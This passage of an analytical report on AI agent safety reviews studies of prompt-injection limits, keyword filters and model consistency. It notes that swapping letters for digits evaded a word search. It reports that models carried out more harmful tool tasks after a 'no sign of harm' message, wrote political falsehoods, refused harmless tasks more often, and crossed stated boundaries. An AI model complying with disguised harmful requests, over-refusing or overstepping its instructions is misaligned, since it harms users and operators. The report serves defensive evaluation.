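| Model | No added limits | Spotlighting only | All limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
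| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% |

Khan and colleagues found that limits produced a statistically significant improvement only in MAI Code and Gemma, the two models that did worst without them. The other four showed no significant change, and two models carried out more harmful tool tasks with the limits. This fits the delegation model, in which a cap helps less as the manager's bias shrinks. Gemma with limits had a lower rate of harmful replies than any of the four stronger models without them, so an operator might gain as much safety from limits as from a better model. However, the margin was only one harmful reply in 225, and each model had a single run.

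The evidence that strong models gain nothing is also weaker than it looks. Haiku 4.5's harmful replies fell from nine to two, a larger proportional drop than in either statistically significant result. The reported *p*-value for this model, the probability of a difference at least this large if the limits had no effect, is 0.21. The test the researchers used would give at most about 0.07 for nine and two harmful replies, so their calculation probably also included harmless requests. They also ran 18 such tests without correcting for the number of tests, and chance alone would make about one look significant.

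The word search added little protection. Attacks it flagged were no less likely to succeed than attacks it missed, which suggests that the general instructions and spotlighting produced most of the benefit. Spotlighting alone stopped every hidden instruction on all six models. The word search was also easy to evade. It flagged 39% of attacks in plain text, but only 0.4% when the attacker replaced letters with similar-looking digits, as in "h4ck".

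Some attacks that evaded the search succeeded more often than they would have with no limits at all. To reduce over-refusal, the software sent the model a message with each unflagged request, stating that it had found no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. On disguised attacks, Haiku 5.5 carried out none of the harmful tool tasks without the software and 16% with it. For MAI Code, the rate rose from 12% to 28%. Each model had only 25 such tasks, so each increase represents four tasks. But the message seems clearly responsible, because rewording it so that it no longer implied the request was safe lowered the rates to 0% and 8%.

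Khan and colleagues tested the rewording on four models, and all four refused more harmless tool tasks. They also refused more of these tasks when the researchers removed the message entirely. The increases ranged from 4 to 28 percentage points. An instruction can make a model more likely to refuse or to comply, but it doesn't help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

An earlier version shows that an instruction can make a model less safe even when no attacker disguises a request. It told models not to refuse requests outside a list of serious harms. Misinformation was not on the list, and Haiku 4.5 began writing persuasive political falsehoods that it had refused to write before. The researchers had developed that version on Haiku 4.5, but it also appeared to make GPT-5.3-Codex less safe. That model's harmful replies rose from 1.3% to 10.7% of harmful requests, although the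 overall change was not statistically significant.

Khan and colleagues then tried the opposite, a two-sentence prompt for requests with no warning signs. In a small test, GPT-5.3-Codex's unsafe replies rose from two to eight. It completed tasks that it had refused under the longer prompt, including one to publish a fabricated exposé of a company. The longer prompt had made the model more cautious in cases that the word search could not detect. Operators therefore have to test each set of instructions on the model they will use, and test again when either changes.

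### Being right every time

A model with good judgment can still fail if it doesn't use that judgment consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked the models each question several times.

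The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and each could get at least one answer right in every group. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, their average score fell to 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between its best and its reliable performance.

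Errors accumulate over a long task, which is an argument against relying on judgment where every decision counts. If an agent makes the right choice 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 54% chance of making 20 decisions without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 98%. An operator who sees a 97% benchmark score may think the agent is nearly perfect, but a user who gives it a long task will often encounter an error.

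The exam probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five leading models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model that miscounts mugs may still reliably recognise that a tight chest could be an emergency, but nobody has run an equivalent test on decisions about safety.

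Whether an operator can fix inconsistency depends on whether the errors are random. *EarthRecord* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about four decades of satellite images, asked 12 models each of 226 questions three times. The table shows four of the models, and the last column shows how often each would be right if software took the answer it gave at least twice.

| Model | Right on an average try | Right all three times | Right at least twice |
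|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 81% | 68% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% | 40% |

Asking each question three times would help Haiku 5.5 noticeably but would hardly help Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, the stronger model, got 20 questions wrong every time and was inconsistent on only 13, so most of its mistakes were repeatable. In the delegation model's terms, these mistakes are more like bias, which averaging does not remove, than noise.

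Repeatable mistakes are easier for testers to find than occasional ones. If a health assistant always misses a particular drug interaction, a single test of that interaction will reveal the mistake, and the operator can add a narrow rule or a fixed warning. If it misses the interaction only one time in ten, a tester needs about 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake.

Inconsistency also undermines some limits. *Humanity's First Exam* includes a category of questions that test whether a model follows strict instructions about what not to write. A model that occasionally fails to follow such an instruction will do the same with a rule in its system prompt. Agents have also crossed boundaries stated plainly in their instructions. Withholding a tool avoids this problem, because an agent without the tool to delete a patient's records will fail every time it tries.
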